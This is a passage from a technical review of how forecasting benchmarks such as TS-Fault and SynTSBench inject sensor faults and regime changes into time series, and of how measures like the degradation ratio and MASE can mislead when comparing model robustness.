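| Time compression | Speeds up half of the window, repeating the final reading if the data run out | 10 times faster |
| Stuck sensor | Repeats one reading over a fraction s of the window | 95 of 96 values |
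| Missing data | Repeats the last reading before a gap, in all channels, over a fraction s/2 of the window | 48 of 96 values |

The strongest spike in the town would be 75 MW, less than a sixth of the error from the slipped decimal point. Windmann and colleagues chose these limits to make datasets comparable and did not estimate them from how often real faults occur. A good score is therefore evidence of robustness only to faults up to that size.

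The position of a spike can matter even more than its size. In a 96-hour forecast, the naive method repeats the last reading, so a spike of 7.5 standard deviations there adds 7.5² = 56.25 to the MSE, and a spike anywhere else has no effect. The daily seasonal-naive method repeats the last 24 readings, so a spike in any one of them adds 2.34. If the spike falls at random on one of 95 readings, as Windmann and colleagues place it, it adds 0.59 on average to either method's MSE, and the two look equally robust. If it always falls on the last reading, it adds 24 times as much error to the naive method as to the seasonal one. Random placement therefore estimates the average harm from faults that can occur at any time. TS-Fault places faults deliberately, which estimates the harm from badly timed ones.

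A longer gap removes more data and is also more likely to affect the last daily cycle, which many models copy. In a 96-hour window, a randomly placed 6-hour gap has a 27% chance of overlapping the last day, and a 48-hour gap has a 50% chance. Windmann and colleagues reran their tests with several settings changed, but they kept the same rules for the length and starting point of gaps.

In multivariate data, the degradation ratio also depends on which channels are damaged and how many. Except for missing data, the rules in the table damage one randomly chosen channel at the lowest severities and half of the channels at the highest. One dataset comes from a wind turbine with 65 channels, and the models forecast only its power output. On average, the power channel is damaged in about a quarter of the windows. A model that relied mainly on past power would have clean power data in the other three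 quarters, which would make its degradation ratio look milder.

The choice of forecast targets also affects which fault appears most harmful. When all seven models forecast every channel of ETTh1, a dataset of electricity-transformer measurements, 96 hours ahead, stuck or missing readings did the most harm to each of them. When they forecast only the oil temperature, the most harmful fault for every model was either random noise or a sensor that understates the size of its readings.

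The rules for missing data and stuck sensors also specify the value used to fill the gap. In the town's six-hour outage, the true load is 35 MW. If the last reading before the gap was 45 MW, repeating it makes each filled value 10 MW too high. Filling with zeros makes each value 35 MW too low, which gives a squared error about 12 times as large. A test that repeats the last reading therefore provides little evidence about how models handle zero-filled gaps. It also provides no evidence about masking, because Windmann and colleagues did not give the models a missing-value marker.

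Researchers also have to decide how to combine results across severities. For the two copying rules, the added MSE is proportional to the square of the severity, so averaging over evenly spread severities gives a third of the value at full severity. Windmann and colleagues also tried a distribution that favours mild faults, which would reduce the average to a sixth of that value. Switching to this distribution didn't change which model had the lowest degradation ratio on any of the four datasets, but it changed which had the lowest fault-time error on two. On road-traffic data, for example, PatchTST replaced ModernTCN, a convolutional network.

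Their headline score averages the ratio for each fault over all severities, then takes the most harmful fault for each model. It therefore measures the effect of the worst kind of fault at typical strength, and that fault may differ between models. In TS-Fault, the choice between mean and median also matters. Of the 21 models, the three foundation models have the highest mean errors during faults, but they rank 10th, 17th and 18th by median relative degradation (the degradation ratio minus one).

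### When the measures disagree

The first three models in the table below are invented. The constant forecaster always predicts the long-run mean of a series with variance 1. The last two rows come from Windmann and colleagues' road-traffic results, where missing data was the worst fault for both models.

| Model | Clean error | Fault-time error | Degradation ratio | Absolute degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
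| A | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.759 | 1.68 | 0.306 |
| Seasonal-naive | 1.270 | 1.537 | 1.21 | 0.267 |

Model A is a better choice than B because it is more accurate both with and without the fault, even though its degradation ratio is worse and its absolute degradation is the same. Similarly, the seasonal-naive rule degrades less than PatchTST on both measures, but its error with the fault is twice as high.

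The constant forecaster gets a perfect ratio because it ignores its input. It is useful mainly as a reference, because a model whose error under a fault exceeds 1 would have done better to forecast the mean. Trained models can also combine a good ratio with poor forecasts. On ETTh1, a recurrent network had the best ratio, 1.06, but its error on clean input, 0.664, was higher than DLinear's error under its worst fault, 0.548.

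The ratio also tends to penalise accurate models. If the damage adds an average of S to a model's clean squared error C, the ratio is 1 + S/C. When the damage shifts two models' forecasts by the same amount, the more accurate model therefore gets the worse ratio. Zhao and colleagues point out this effect in their own results. N-BEATS, a network with a clean error of 0.449, had an absolute degradation of 21.1 and a ratio of 55, while FEDformer, a transformer with a clean error of 1.072, had an absolute degradation of 23.2 and a ratio of 23.

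Relative degradation, the measure used to rank robustness, has clean error in its denominator, so some of the reported negative correlation between clean accuracy and robustness may come from the division alone. Using the median over test configurations limits the influence of extreme cases but still leaves clean error in the denominator. However, the division cannot explain the largest gaps in robustness, because average clean errors differ less than threefold across the 21 models, while average ratios range from about 1 to 555.

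Averaging ratios across datasets adds a further distortion. In TS-Fault, DLinear's average error is 0.562 on clean input and 66.85 on damaged input, a ratio of 119. Zhao and colleagues report 197 because they average the ratios from each dataset, one of which is 676.

Expected error is more useful for choosing a model than any single measure. If a fraction p of input windows contains the fault, the expected error is (1 − p)C + pF, where C is the error on clean windows and F is the error on faulty ones. On the road-traffic data, missing data raises PatchTST's error from 0.453 to 0.759 and ModernTCN's from 0.575 to 0.728. ModernTCN has the lower error under the fault, but its expected error is lower only if such gaps affect more than about 80% of windows. An operator who loses far more from large errors than from small ones would need to give large errors more weight.

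### Scaled errors with a damaged denominator

Forecasters often use the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to compare accuracy across series of different scales. It divides the forecast's MAE by the average absolute error that the naive or seasonal-naive rule makes on the series' history. If that history contains the damage, the denominator grows and the score improves.

Suppose the town's load usually differs by 4 MW from the load at the same hour a day earlier. A forecast that misses by 3 MW then has a MASE of 0.75. The slipped decimal point distorts two of the week's 144 day-to-day differences, which raises their average, the denominator of MASE, to almost 11 MW. Even if the fault doubled the forecast error to 6 MW, the MASE would fall to about 0.55, and the forecast would appear to have improved.

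Nixtla's *Robustness testing with known ground truth*, a guide to the company's data generator, warns against computing the MASE denominator from the contaminated history and uses the clean series instead. In its example, adding spikes and dips to 16% of the history raises the MASE from 0.722 to 1.157. With the noise and spike sizes in that example, the contaminated history would make the denominator about four times as large, so the MASE would appear to fall to about 0.29. The example refits a simple model to the contaminated history, so the 60% rise in error reflects changes to the model's parameters as well as to its input.

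Dividing errors by the damaged window's standard deviation causes the same problem. In the town example, the misplaced decimal point would make every squared error 16 times smaller.

A forecast can be poor even when its correctly scaled average error is low. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built the TIME forecasting benchmark, show a TimesFM-2.5 forecast that has a good MASE of 0.662 but misses the spikes that characterise the series.

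### Faults already in the clean data

In a paired test, the unaltered copy is treated as clean, but real records often already contain faults. According to Qiao and colleagues, widely used benchmarks include variables with extreme outliers or excessive missing values. The curated data of Windmann and colleagues also contain filled gaps. In their Beijing air-quality series, gaps in the forecast variable last up to 24 hours and are filled by repeating the last reading before the gap. These repeated readings make up 1.34% of the future values used for scoring, so a small part of the score depends on how well forecasts match filled-in values.

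Faults already in the data lower the ratio, which makes a model look more robust than it is. Suppose faults in the recorded future values add 0.20 to both of model A's forecast errors, raising them from 0.40 and 0.80 to 0.60 and 1.00. The ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.67, while the absolute degradation stays at 0.40.

Faults already in the input window are harder to correct for, because they change the effect of the faults a test adds. The first false reading of 550 MW nearly quadruples the standard deviation of the town's week of readings. A second raises it by only about another 40%, so a model that uses instance normalisation might appear to tolerate the second fault well.

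Cleaning the data first requires judging which values are faults. Qiao and colleagues flag a value when it lies more than nine interquartile ranges from the local median, and they replace it with the preceding valid reading. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values. The team chose this high threshold to keep genuine spikes, and people review the automatic report before finalising each dataset. For normally distributed values, nine interquartile ranges equal about 12 standard deviations, so the filter would keep even the strongest spike in Windmann and colleagues' test. A benchmark cleaned this way can therefore still contain outliers as large as the ones researchers inject.

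### The case for scenario-grounded tests

Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue in the position paper *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that forecasting benchmarks should test named failures instead of random noise. Each test case would include the rule used to damage the data, the rule's parameters in terms a domain expert would recognise, and a difficulty score that rises with those parameters. The cases would cover short events and lasting regime changes, in single variables and in groups of variables. All three also worked on TS-Fault, which puts much of this proposal into practice.

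The paper mainly argues that independent noise cannot represent a shock that builds and fades, or an outage caused by stress on the grid. That is correct, but paired tests with structured faults, such as stuck sensors and stretched cycles, already exist. The paper's leading examples, the Texas winter storm of February 2021 and the COVID-19 lockdowns, are also hard to reproduce by corrupting only the input, because they changed electricity demand itself and therefore the target values to be forecast. The proposed framework allows for a changed target but does not explain how to construct one.

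One of three objections that Zhao, Xu and Xue answer is that larger foundation models will eventually have seen enough failures in training to handle new ones. They reply that the failures that matter are new by definition, and that good performance on past failures cannot show whether a model learned the mechanism or memorised the example. But many faults, such as stuck meters and zeros stored by databases, recur in the same way year after year, so more training data could well help with those. The reply is a good reason to test large models on constructed faults, but the paper reports no such tests.

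The paper also presents constructed faults as a defence against memorised test data. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, cites a count in which only 6% of the 401 datasets used across 22 foundation models had never appeared in any of the models' training data. The defence is only partial because, although a newly damaged window cannot have been in the training data, a paired test keeps the original future. A model that had memorised the series might reproduce that future from the undamaged part of the window, which would make it look robust. If the damage disrupted this recall instead, the ratio would exaggerate the model's sensitivity to faults.

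Another objection is that synthetic failures are less realistic than recorded ones. Zhao, Xu and Xue respond that realism depends on preserving a failure's structure, and that real failures are too rare to provide enough test cases. The point about scarcity is convincing, and they note that developers of autonomous vehicles already rely on constructed scenarios. But someone still has to check that synthetic failures have the right structure, and TS-Fault leaves large-scale field validation to future work. Windmann and colleagues suggest a practical check, comparing model rankings under simulated and recorded faults from the same system.

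The last objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. If the fault parameters are public, developers can tune their models to them. The proposed safeguard is to publish the fault types but test on unseen combinations of parameters. This prevents developers from memorising the settings, but they can still train on endless examples from the same generator. Windmann and colleagues use a stricter split, with seven types of fault for training and eight different ones for scoring. Neither safeguard stops a developer from improving the degradation ratio by making a model respond less to its input, but reporting the clean and fault-time errors alongside the ratio would expose this tactic.

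## Experiments on artificial series with a known signal

Real records contain an unknown amount of noise, so it is hard to tell how much of a forecast's error comes from the model and how much from noise in the readings used to score it. Some researchers therefore create artificial series by adding noise n(t) to a chosen signal x(t), such as a sine wave, to produce the observations y(t) = x(t) + n(t). They can then compare a forecast ŷ with either the noisy observations or the signal.

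When the future noise is unrelated to the forecast, the two errors differ by the noise variance σ²:

average of (y − ŷ)² = average of (x − ŷ)² + σ²

If σ² is 1, a model with a squared error of 0.03 against the signal scores 1.03 against the observations, and a model with 0.09 scores 1.09. The second model's error against the signal is three times as large, but its score against the observations is only about 6% higher.

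### Noise in SynTSBench

*SynTSBench* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports both errors. The benchmark covers 11 trend shapes, 10 periodic patterns, random processes and groups of linked variables. Its robustness tests use five signals: a straight line, an S-shaped trend, a sine wave with a period of 20 steps, a sum of two sine waves and a sum of five. Fifteen models trained on the first 70% of each 5,000-step series, then forecast 96 steps from 96-step windows in the last 20%.

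The noise covers the whole series, including the training data, the test inputs and the observed future. Tan and colleagues set its strength in decibels (dB). At 20 dB the signal's variance is 100 times the noise variance, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the noise variance is ten times the signal's.

At −10 dB, 14 of the 15 models had errors between 1.03 and 1.09 against the observations. Their errors against the signal ranged from 0.025 for TimesNet to 0.082 for PatchTST. The remaining model, N-HiTS, a fully connected network that samples the window at several rates, had errors of 2.20 against the observations and 1.22 against the signal. Tan and colleagues conclude that it fitted the noise.

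These errors are in rescaled units, in which the noisy series has a variance of about 1. In these units, a sine wave under −10 dB noise has a variance of 0.09, so a flat forecast at the mean would have an error of 0.09 against the signal. PatchTST's average error of 0.082 is close to that, although the average also includes trends, for which a flat forecast would do worse.

### Anomalies in SynTSBench

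The anomaly tests add four kinds of disturbance to series that already have 20 dB noise:

- isolated outliers of random size, at 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the points
- one, three or five pulses, each of which disturbs several consecutive values
- sudden shifts in level
- sudden changes in slope

All the damage lies in the first 80% of each series, which the models use for training and validation. The test part has none, although the earliest test windows may include some damaged data from before it. The results therefore measure the effect of contaminated training data, not of damage in the input at forecast time. A model that tolerates one may not tolerate the other, as Ekstrand and colleagues found with RobustTSF.

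The table gives each model's MSE. The noise column shows the error against the signal at −10 dB, and the rows are sorted by the error after training with 10% outliers.

| Model | Strong noise | No anomalies | 10% outliers | Three pulses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeKAN (learnable activation functions) | 0.0314 | 0.0207 | 0.0163 | 0.0358 |
| N-BEATS (fully connected) | 0.0588 | 0.0225 | 0.0191 | 0.0208 |
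| TimeMixer (fully connected) | 0.0309 | 0.0206 | 0.0206 | 0.0255 |
| PaiFilter (frequency filter) | 0.0300 | 0.0205 | 0.0209 | 0.0226 |
| PatchTST (patches and attention) | 0.0820 | 0.0257 | 0.0280 | 0.0381 |
| TexFilter (frequency filter) | 0.0318 | 0.0207 | 0.0314 | 0.0213 |
| iTransformer | 0.0432 | 0.0209 | 0.0361 | 0.0387 |
| TimesNet (convolutional) | 0.0254 | 0.0203 | 0.0542 | 0.0285 |
| DLinear (linear) | 0.0542 | 0.0390 | 0.0579 | 0.1513 |
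| SegRNN (recurrent) | 0.0640 | 0.0863 | 0.0669 | 0.1078 |
| CATS (attention) | 0.0533 | 0.0231 | 0.0672 | 0.0344 |
| Autoformer (early transformer) | 0.0648 | 0.0935 | 0.0726 | 0.1271 |
| TimeLLM (adapted language model) | 0.0411 | 0.0447 | 0.0793 | 0.0489 |
| TSMixer (fully connected) | 0.0471 | 0.0277 | 0.2046 | 0.2714 |
| N-HiTS (fully connected) | 1.2221 | 0.0410 | 0.4161 | 42.4089 |

The models rank differently under outliers than under noise. TimesNet falls from first under noise to eighth under outliers, while N-BEATS rises from eleventh to second and PatchTST from fourteenth to fifth. TimeKAN, TimeMixer and PaiFilter are in the top four in both rankings. The ranking also changes with the type of anomaly, as TimeKAN is first with isolated outliers but seventh with three pulses. Some of the reordering may occur because the noise also affects the test inputs, while the anomalies do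 not.

Comparisons across columns are less reliable. TimeKAN's error falls from 0.0207 to 0.0163 when 10% of the earlier values become outliers, but the outliers are unlikely to have improved the model. The error probably falls because Tan and colleagues score these tests on normalised values, and outliers inflate the standard deviation that divides every error. Within a column, all models share the same units, so their errors are comparable. TimesNet and TimeKAN have almost the same error without anomalies, but with 10% outliers TimesNet's error is 3.3 times TimeKAN's.

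Noise in the test data also hides some of the harm from contaminated training. At 20 dB and without anomalies, TimesNet's error was 0.0142 against the observations and 0.0006 against the signal. If contaminated training had multiplied its error against the signal by ten, its error against the observations would have risen by only 38%. Only one error is reported for the anomaly experiments, and its size shows that it includes the noise. The error of N-BEATS and TimeKAN against the signal could therefore have grown considerably, even though Tan and colleagues describe the two models' degradation as negligible.

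N-HiTS had an error of 0.037 with one pulse, 42.4 with three and 3.9 with five. Going from three pulses to five should not cut the error tenfold, so chance in training or in the pulses' positions probably played a large part. Tan and colleagues report no error bars because the patterns are deterministic, but training and the placement of outliers still involve chance.

The benchmark's three foundation models were not included in the anomaly tests. On undamaged periodic signals, Chronos-Bolt had an MSE of 0.53 and Time-MoE had 0.06. A flat forecast would have an MSE of about 1.

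### Noise and impulses in the test input

Janssen, Schaller and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Benchmarking M-LTSF*, come closer to testing damaged input. They generate 800 variables from sine, sawtooth and square waves and add one of five types of noise. One type, impulse noise, consists of narrow bumps with random times, widths and heights. They give the models noisy windows and score their forecasts against the noise-free future. Each result is an average of nine runs.

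At the strongest noise setting, where noise and signal have equal power, Brownian noise harmed all four models the most. This noise is a running sum of random shocks, so it drifts as a genuine trend might. Janssen and colleagues describe iTransformer as sensitive to impulse noise but more consistent across noise types than S-Mamba, a recurrent-style network that did best overall. The training data contained the same noise as the test inputs, so the results apply to noise the models had already seen. A model trained only on clean data might respond differently to impulses.

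In *TimeSynth*, Haque, Goudar and colleagues (2026) generate waves whose parameters come from recordings of pulse and heart activity. They keep the training data clean and add noise only at test time, using only Gaussian noise of 20 dB or weaker. Besides MAE, they measure the error in the dominant frequency and in phase, which is how far the forecast wave runs ahead of or behind the true one. The phase error rose most for waves with a trend and a slowly changing amplitude.

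The linear models' phase errors barely changed under noise because they were already large. On clean signals, DLinear's average phase error was eight times PatchTST's. Haque and colleagues found that the linear models' forecasts collapsed to a simple oscillation or to the mean, so they look stable under noise, just as a constant forecast would.

### Changes in period and phase

Haque and colleagues also tested the models at frequencies outside the training range. In one family of signals, the training waves had periods of about 9 to 12 steps, and the most distant test waves had periods of 17 to 29 or 6 to 7 steps. All models made larger frequency errors as the test frequencies got further from the training range. Nonlinear models such as PatchTST sometimes followed the new timing and sometimes were far off.

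In Haque and colleagues' test, the new period covers the entire window and the future, so it is a lasting change rather than a periodicity break. A model that adapts fully to a new period would do well in this test but could do badly after a single late cycle.

Two of their signal families do vary in timing within the window. The simpler one is

s(t) = A · sin(2πft + β · sin(2πf′t)) + c

The inner sine shifts the wave alternately ahead of and behind a wave of constant frequency. This alternation has a lower frequency, f′, and β controls the size of the shifts. The variation is regular and continues into the future, so a model has to learn it rather than ignore it.

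Janssen and colleagues draw each wave's frequency and phase once and keep them fixed for the whole series. They found that errors rose sharply when the window was shorter than a cycle, and the average MSE was about 0.575 higher in the lowest frequency band than in the best one. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove a related limit for a repeating waveform whose shape is unknown. If the window covers S steps of a period of L, no model that sees only the window can achieve an average squared error below v · (1 − S/L), where v is the minimum error at a phase the window does not cover. By the same reasoning, if a window holds one daily cycle and a break spoils six of its hours, the average error cannot fall below a quarter of v, even for a model that recognises the break perfectly. A second, undamaged cycle would remove this limit.

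None of these experiments includes a single cycle that is delayed, shortened or reshaped before the normal pattern resumes, so they cannot test the prediction that a model copying the last cycle would repeat the departure in full. SynTSBench's pulses are temporary, but they change the level of the series rather than its timing, and the test part contains none. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark omits patterns that change over time. Transient breaks remain largely untested on artificial series. The closest tests are the stretched and compressed windows of Windmann and colleagues, which start from real records.

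The missing experiment would be simple to run, as long as the clean and damaged copies share the same base series. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SynForecast* that some generators draw the signal and the damage from one stream of random numbers, so adding an anomaly can also change the base series, invalidating a paired test. Their generator gives each type of damage a separate random stream, so it can add changepoints, anomalies and missing values without changing the base series. It would need a further rule to add a temporary change in timing.

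### Spikes that belong to the signal

In one experiment, Tan and colleagues generated a series with a genuine pulse every 96 steps and gave the models windows of 96 steps, so the correct forecast contains another pulse. TSMixer correctly predicted its time and height. Several models with normalisation layers, including PaiFilter and TimeMixer, predicted pulses that were much too small. Removing all normalisation layers from iTransformer greatly improved its forecasts.

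Tan and colleagues conclude that normalisation discards information about absolute size. The iTransformer result supports this conclusion, but removing every normalisation layer does not isolate the effect of rescaling the window. DLinear and SegRNN also lack normalisation layers and did less well than TSMixer, so leaving out these layers is not enough to match TSMixer.

TSMixer was also the second-worst model after training with false pulses. A model that reproduces real pulses at full height may have little protection against false ones, but the link is only suggestive because only one of the two experiments damages the training data.

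### Why smooth waves are an easy case

A sine wave obeys the rule x(t+1) = 2cos(ω) · x(t) − x(t−1), where ω is 2π divided by the period. Its last two values therefore determine all later ones, and a window of 96 values is far more than a forecaster needs. Because the rule is linear, a linear model can forecast such a signal almost perfectly. DLinear's MSE on the clean 20-step wave was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

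Many sets of weights give an exact forecast of this wave, but they respond very differently to an error of *a* in the last value:

- A model that uses only the last two values shifts its forecast by up to 3.2*a*.
- A model that copies the last cycle shifts it by *a*, once per cycle.
- A model that fits the wave to the whole window shifts it by about 0.02*a* at most.

All three have zero error on the clean wave, so training on it does not favour any of them. Training on noisy data favours the fit to the whole window, because that fit averages the noise out. A model from SynTSBench's noise tests may therefore tolerate a spike far better than the same network trained on clean data.

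The linear models probably did worse in TimeSynth because they had to forecast many frequencies with one set of weights. The slowest and fastest training waves drift 2.5 cycles apart over the 100-step horizon. Fixed weights cannot forecast all of the waves accurately, and a forecast close to the mean limits the squared error.

Smooth signals also make faults easy to spot. A wave with an amplitude of 1 and a period of 20 never changes by more than 0.31 from one step to the next, so a jump of 2 must be a fault. A filter that keeps only the wave's own frequency removes about 98% of a single spike's energy. This may be one reason PaiFilter did well. A town's electricity load rises steeply in the morning and can change suddenly with the weather, so a filter that removes abrupt changes would remove some of these real ones too.

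SynTSBench includes a square wave, a signal with genuine jumps, on which every model had an MSE of at least 0.085 even without noise. The anomaly tests leave out the square wave, so they only cover signals in which any abrupt change is an anomaly.

Tan and colleagues defend the realism of their benchmark by comparing 13 models on artificial and real data. TexFilter, TimeMixer and PaiFilter took the first three places in the same order on both, although TimesNet fell from fourth to ninth. The artificial series in this comparison imitate processes such as retail sales and network traffic, and contain no injected anomalies. The agreement supports using the benchmark to judge ordinary accuracy, but the comparison does not test whether the anomaly rankings also hold on real data.

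## Faults placed where they do the most damage

TS-Fault, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, uses a scoring rule to place each fault in the part of the input window where it should matter most, rather than at random. It tests 21 models on six real datasets with four types of fault, called modes, at five levels of difficulty. That makes 120 configurations, each with 20 pairs of clean and damaged windows. Every window has 336 steps, and the models forecast the next 96. Four of the datasets come from electricity transformers, and the other two cover electricity use and weather.

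### How TS-Fault chooses the position

For each candidate stretch W of the window, the software computes a weighted sum of four scores:

S(W) = λ₁ · S_change + λ₂ · S_period + λ₃ · S_volatility + λ₄ · S_influence

- **Change.** The software splits the stretch in half, fits a simple predictor to each half and uses it to predict the other. Large errors mean that the series' behaviour changes within the stretch.
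- **Period.** It estimates the main cycle from the series' correlation with delayed copies of itself. The score is highest for a stretch centred on a peak or a trough.
- **Volatility.** It adds up the variation at several time scales and divides by the stretch's typical spread.
- **Influence.** A reference model forecasts once from the full window and once with the stretch hidden. The score is the squared difference between the two forecasts.

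The software then picks at random among the highest-scoring stretches. The weights λ differ between modes. In the town's data, an evening peak on a day when demand changed abruptly would score highly.

Only the influence score measures which parts of the input a model uses, and it comes from one reference model. A stretch that matters to that model may be irrelevant to another. The last-value (naive) rule uses only the final reading, and its median increase in error is 0% in Modes I and II, so the chosen stretches must usually have left that reading intact. Zhao and colleagues also report no comparison with random positions, so it is unclear how much more harm faults do when the scoring rule places them.

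### A spike with distorted timing

Mode I represents a sensor that briefly misreads while a buffer delays its data. It has three steps:

1. Choose a stretch, with extra weight on volatility and influence.
2. Add an event to it. The event can be a narrow spike, a burst that fades or a short shift in level.
3. Resample the stretch along a distorted clock, so that its contents arrive late, run too fast or too slow, or warp unevenly.

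In the town, this could be a false burst of 30 MW on Thursday evening, after which the whole evening appears two hours late. The real evening peak moves along with the burst, so Mode I combines an outlier with a short periodicity break. The event size and the time distortion both increase with each difficulty level, so the results can't be used to separate their effects.

Mode II adds a similar event to a group of related channels but gives some of them the wrong delay, strength or sign. Each channel looks plausible by itself, but the relationships between the channels are wrong.

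The median increase in error was small in both modes, about 3.7% in Mode I and 0.1% in Mode II. The largest median for any model was 18%, in Mode I, for a transformer designed for series whose statistics drift. PatchTST's was 13%, Chronos's 3% and Moirai's 2%. The rank correlation between clean error and fault-time error was 0.925 in Mode I and 0.952 in Mode II, so the models that were most accurate on clean windows were generally also the most accurate during faults. A 13% increase would take PatchTST's average error from 0.551 to about 0.62, still below the 0.680 of GRU, a recurrent network, on clean data. An operator worried about short, local faults could therefore choose a model by its clean accuracy, at least when the faults don't affect the last few readings.

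### A new regime with missing blocks

Mode III changes the series' behaviour and deletes readings around the change. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a power grid that enters emergency operation while its monitoring drops data. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a switch point τ near the forecast origin.
2. Split the series into trend, seasonal cycle and remainder, and change all three from τ onward. The trend T(t) becomes T(t) + b + β(t − τ), where b is a jump in level and β a change in slope. The cycle gets a new amplitude, period and phase, and the remainder grows.
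3. Blend the old and new series with a weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around τ.
4. Delete blocks of readings, mostly in the middle of the switch and where the series is volatile, and put filler in their place.
5. Score the forecast against the original future, in which none of this happened.

Zhao and colleagues do not state the filler value, so Mode III provides no direct evidence about zeros.

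Suppose the town's series switches at the start of Friday, with b = 10 MW and β = 0.5 MW per hour. By the end of Sunday, 72 hours later, the readings are 46 MW too high. If a model's forecast for Monday stays 46 MW too high, its MSE rises by 2,116 MW². If the forecast also continues the new slope, the MSE rises by about 2,740 MW², so a model that captures the new trend more accurately scores worse.

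Mode III can also be seen as an extreme periodicity break that ends exactly at the forecast origin. The input follows the altered pattern up to its last reading, and the old pattern resumes at the first forecast step.

Mode IV starts with the channels whose past values best predict the others. It makes their sensors drift, saturate, round coarsely or stick at one value. It then adds a delayed, fading copy of the error to the dependent channels and removes some of their readings.

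### Results for the severe modes

The table covers ten of the 21 models. The last three columns give the median increase in error over each model's clean error.

| Model | Clean error | Mean fault-time error | Mode I | Mode III | Mode IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.733 | 0.780 | 0% | 9% | 8% |
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.680 | 0.775 | 0% | 26% | 23% |
| TCN (convolutional) | 0.874 | 7.39 | 0% | 900% | 57% |
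| N-BEATS (fully connected) | 0.449 | 21.6 | 6% | 15,300% | 465% |
| DLinear (linear) | 0.562 | 66.9 | 7% | 25,400% | 1,800% |
| PatchTST (patches and attention) | 0.551 | 86.6 | 13% | 37,300% | 2,900% |
| Last-value rule | 1.238 | 129.5 | 0% | 27,400% | 2,100% |
| Moirai (foundation) | 0.682 | 153.1 | 2% | 45,800% | 4,900% |
| TimesFM (foundation) | 0.516 | 162.7 | 8% | 87,200% | 10,200% |
| Chronos (foundation) | 0.613 | 165.6 | 3% | 69,000% | 5,800% |

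Across all models, the median increase in error was about 18,000% in Mode III and 1,400% in Mode IV. Zhao and colleagues count a tenfold rise in error as a catastrophic failure. They found 537 such failures among the 625 results for Mode III, 347 among the 625 for Mode IV, and none in Modes I and II.

The three foundation models had the highest mean fault-time errors of the 21 models. Only LSTM and GRU, with average degradation ratios of 1.07 and 1.14, kept their mean fault-time error below 1, roughly the error of a constant forecast at the series' mean. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network's hidden state smooths the fault away. For faults this large, the limit on a saturating unit's output probably matters more, and it only helps if no rescaling step multiplies the fault back into the forecast.

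Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap between the modes to the fact that Modes I and II corrupt observations, whereas Modes III and IV alter the process that generates the data. But the modes also differ in the position and duration of the fault, which could also explain the gap. The last-value rule's median increase of 27,400% in Mode III means the damage reached the final reading, which Modes I and II usually left unchanged. Testing a spike on the final reading, or a regime change that ended a day before the forecast origin, would help separate the two explanations, but TS-Fault has no condition designed to isolate either case.

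### How large the faults are

The published results do not include the size of the faults, but it can be estimated from the error of the last-value rule. If a fault moves the last reading by s, the rule's squared error rises by s² on average. The rule's mean error over the four modes is 129.5, and Modes I and II contribute almost nothing, so the average for Modes III and IV is about 2 × 129.5 = 259. Subtracting the clean error and taking the square root gives a typical displacement of 16, which is 16 standard deviations if the errors are in standardised units, as is usual for these datasets.

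This figure is calculated from published averages; Zhao and colleagues do not report it. It is a root mean square over all channels and windows, so the largest faults weigh most heavily. The same method gives about 5 standard deviations at the mildest difficulty level and 24 at the hardest. For the seasonal-naive rule, which copies the last cycle, it gives 15, so the faults displace far more than one reading. The last-value rule's median increases correspond to roughly 18 standard deviations in Mode III and 5 in Mode IV.

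The town's demand averages 50 MW with a standard deviation of 10 MW, so a displacement of 16 standard deviations is 160 MW. A range check that rejects any reading outside the historical extremes would catch it, but a filter that compares each reading with its neighbours might miss it, because a lasting shift also moves the neighbours. After the fault is caught, the operator still needs a forecast from the remaining readings. Rejecting the readings would be a mistake if demand really had tripled.

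Zhao and colleagues argue that each mode imitates documented failures, though they did not take the faults from incident logs. Their argument supports the shape of the faults but not their size, since a sensor can drift the way Mode IV describes and be wrong by only half a standard deviation.

From the mildest level to the hardest, the error of most models rises by a factor of 20 to 28. The displacement grows about fivefold between those levels, so any model that passes on a fixed fraction of it will have about 25 times the squared error. Zhao and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of how each architecture transmits a fault, but the factor is nearly the same for models with very different errors. It is 23.5 for DLinear, 24.2 for PatchTST and 23.2 for the last-value rule. These models differ in the fraction of the displacement that reaches the forecast. By the same calculation as before,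 forecasts in Modes III and IV moved by about 6.5 standard deviations for N-BEATS, 13 for PatchTST and 18 for TimesFM, but by less than half a standard deviation for LSTM and GRU.

Faults this large can change which model is the better choice even when they are rare. PatchTST is more accurate than GRU on clean data, but its average error in Modes III and IV is about 173, compared with 0.87 for GRU. GRU would have the lower expected error if such faults affected more than about one window in 1,300. An operator whose range check removes most of these faults could still prefer PatchTST.

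### Penalising a model for following a change

TS-Fault keeps the original future as the target in all four modes. Zhao and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that it isolates robustness to damaged input. The choice suits sensor faults, including those that start Mode IV.

It does not suit their example for Mode III, a grid emergency, because an emergency changes the load itself, as a new factory does. In the position paper, Zhao and colleagues want benchmarks to identify models that never recalibrate after a regime change, but Mode III gives those models the best scores.

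The foundation models appear to have mostly followed the change. Their forecasts moved by an estimated 17 to 18 standard deviations, only slightly more than the last reading did. Continuing at the new level and extending its slope a little would produce roughly this result. If the regime change had been real, these forecasts might have been among the best.

Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that foundation models rely on learned expectations about periodicity and smoothness, which amplify the error when a fault rewrites the pattern. A simpler possibility is that a zero-shot model has no information about the series beyond the input window, whereas LSTM and GRU learned each dataset's normal level in training and can use it when the input readings are absurd. Both explanations are untested. A useful experiment would add a version of Mode III in which the future also follows the new regime,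 then check whether the ranking of models reverses. The benchmark does not include Chronos-2, whose compression of extreme values might change the result.

### Does clean accuracy predict fragility?

The most striking claim in TS-Fault is that models with better clean accuracy are less robust. Zhao and colleagues rank the 21 models by clean error and by median relative degradation. They compare the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

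ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

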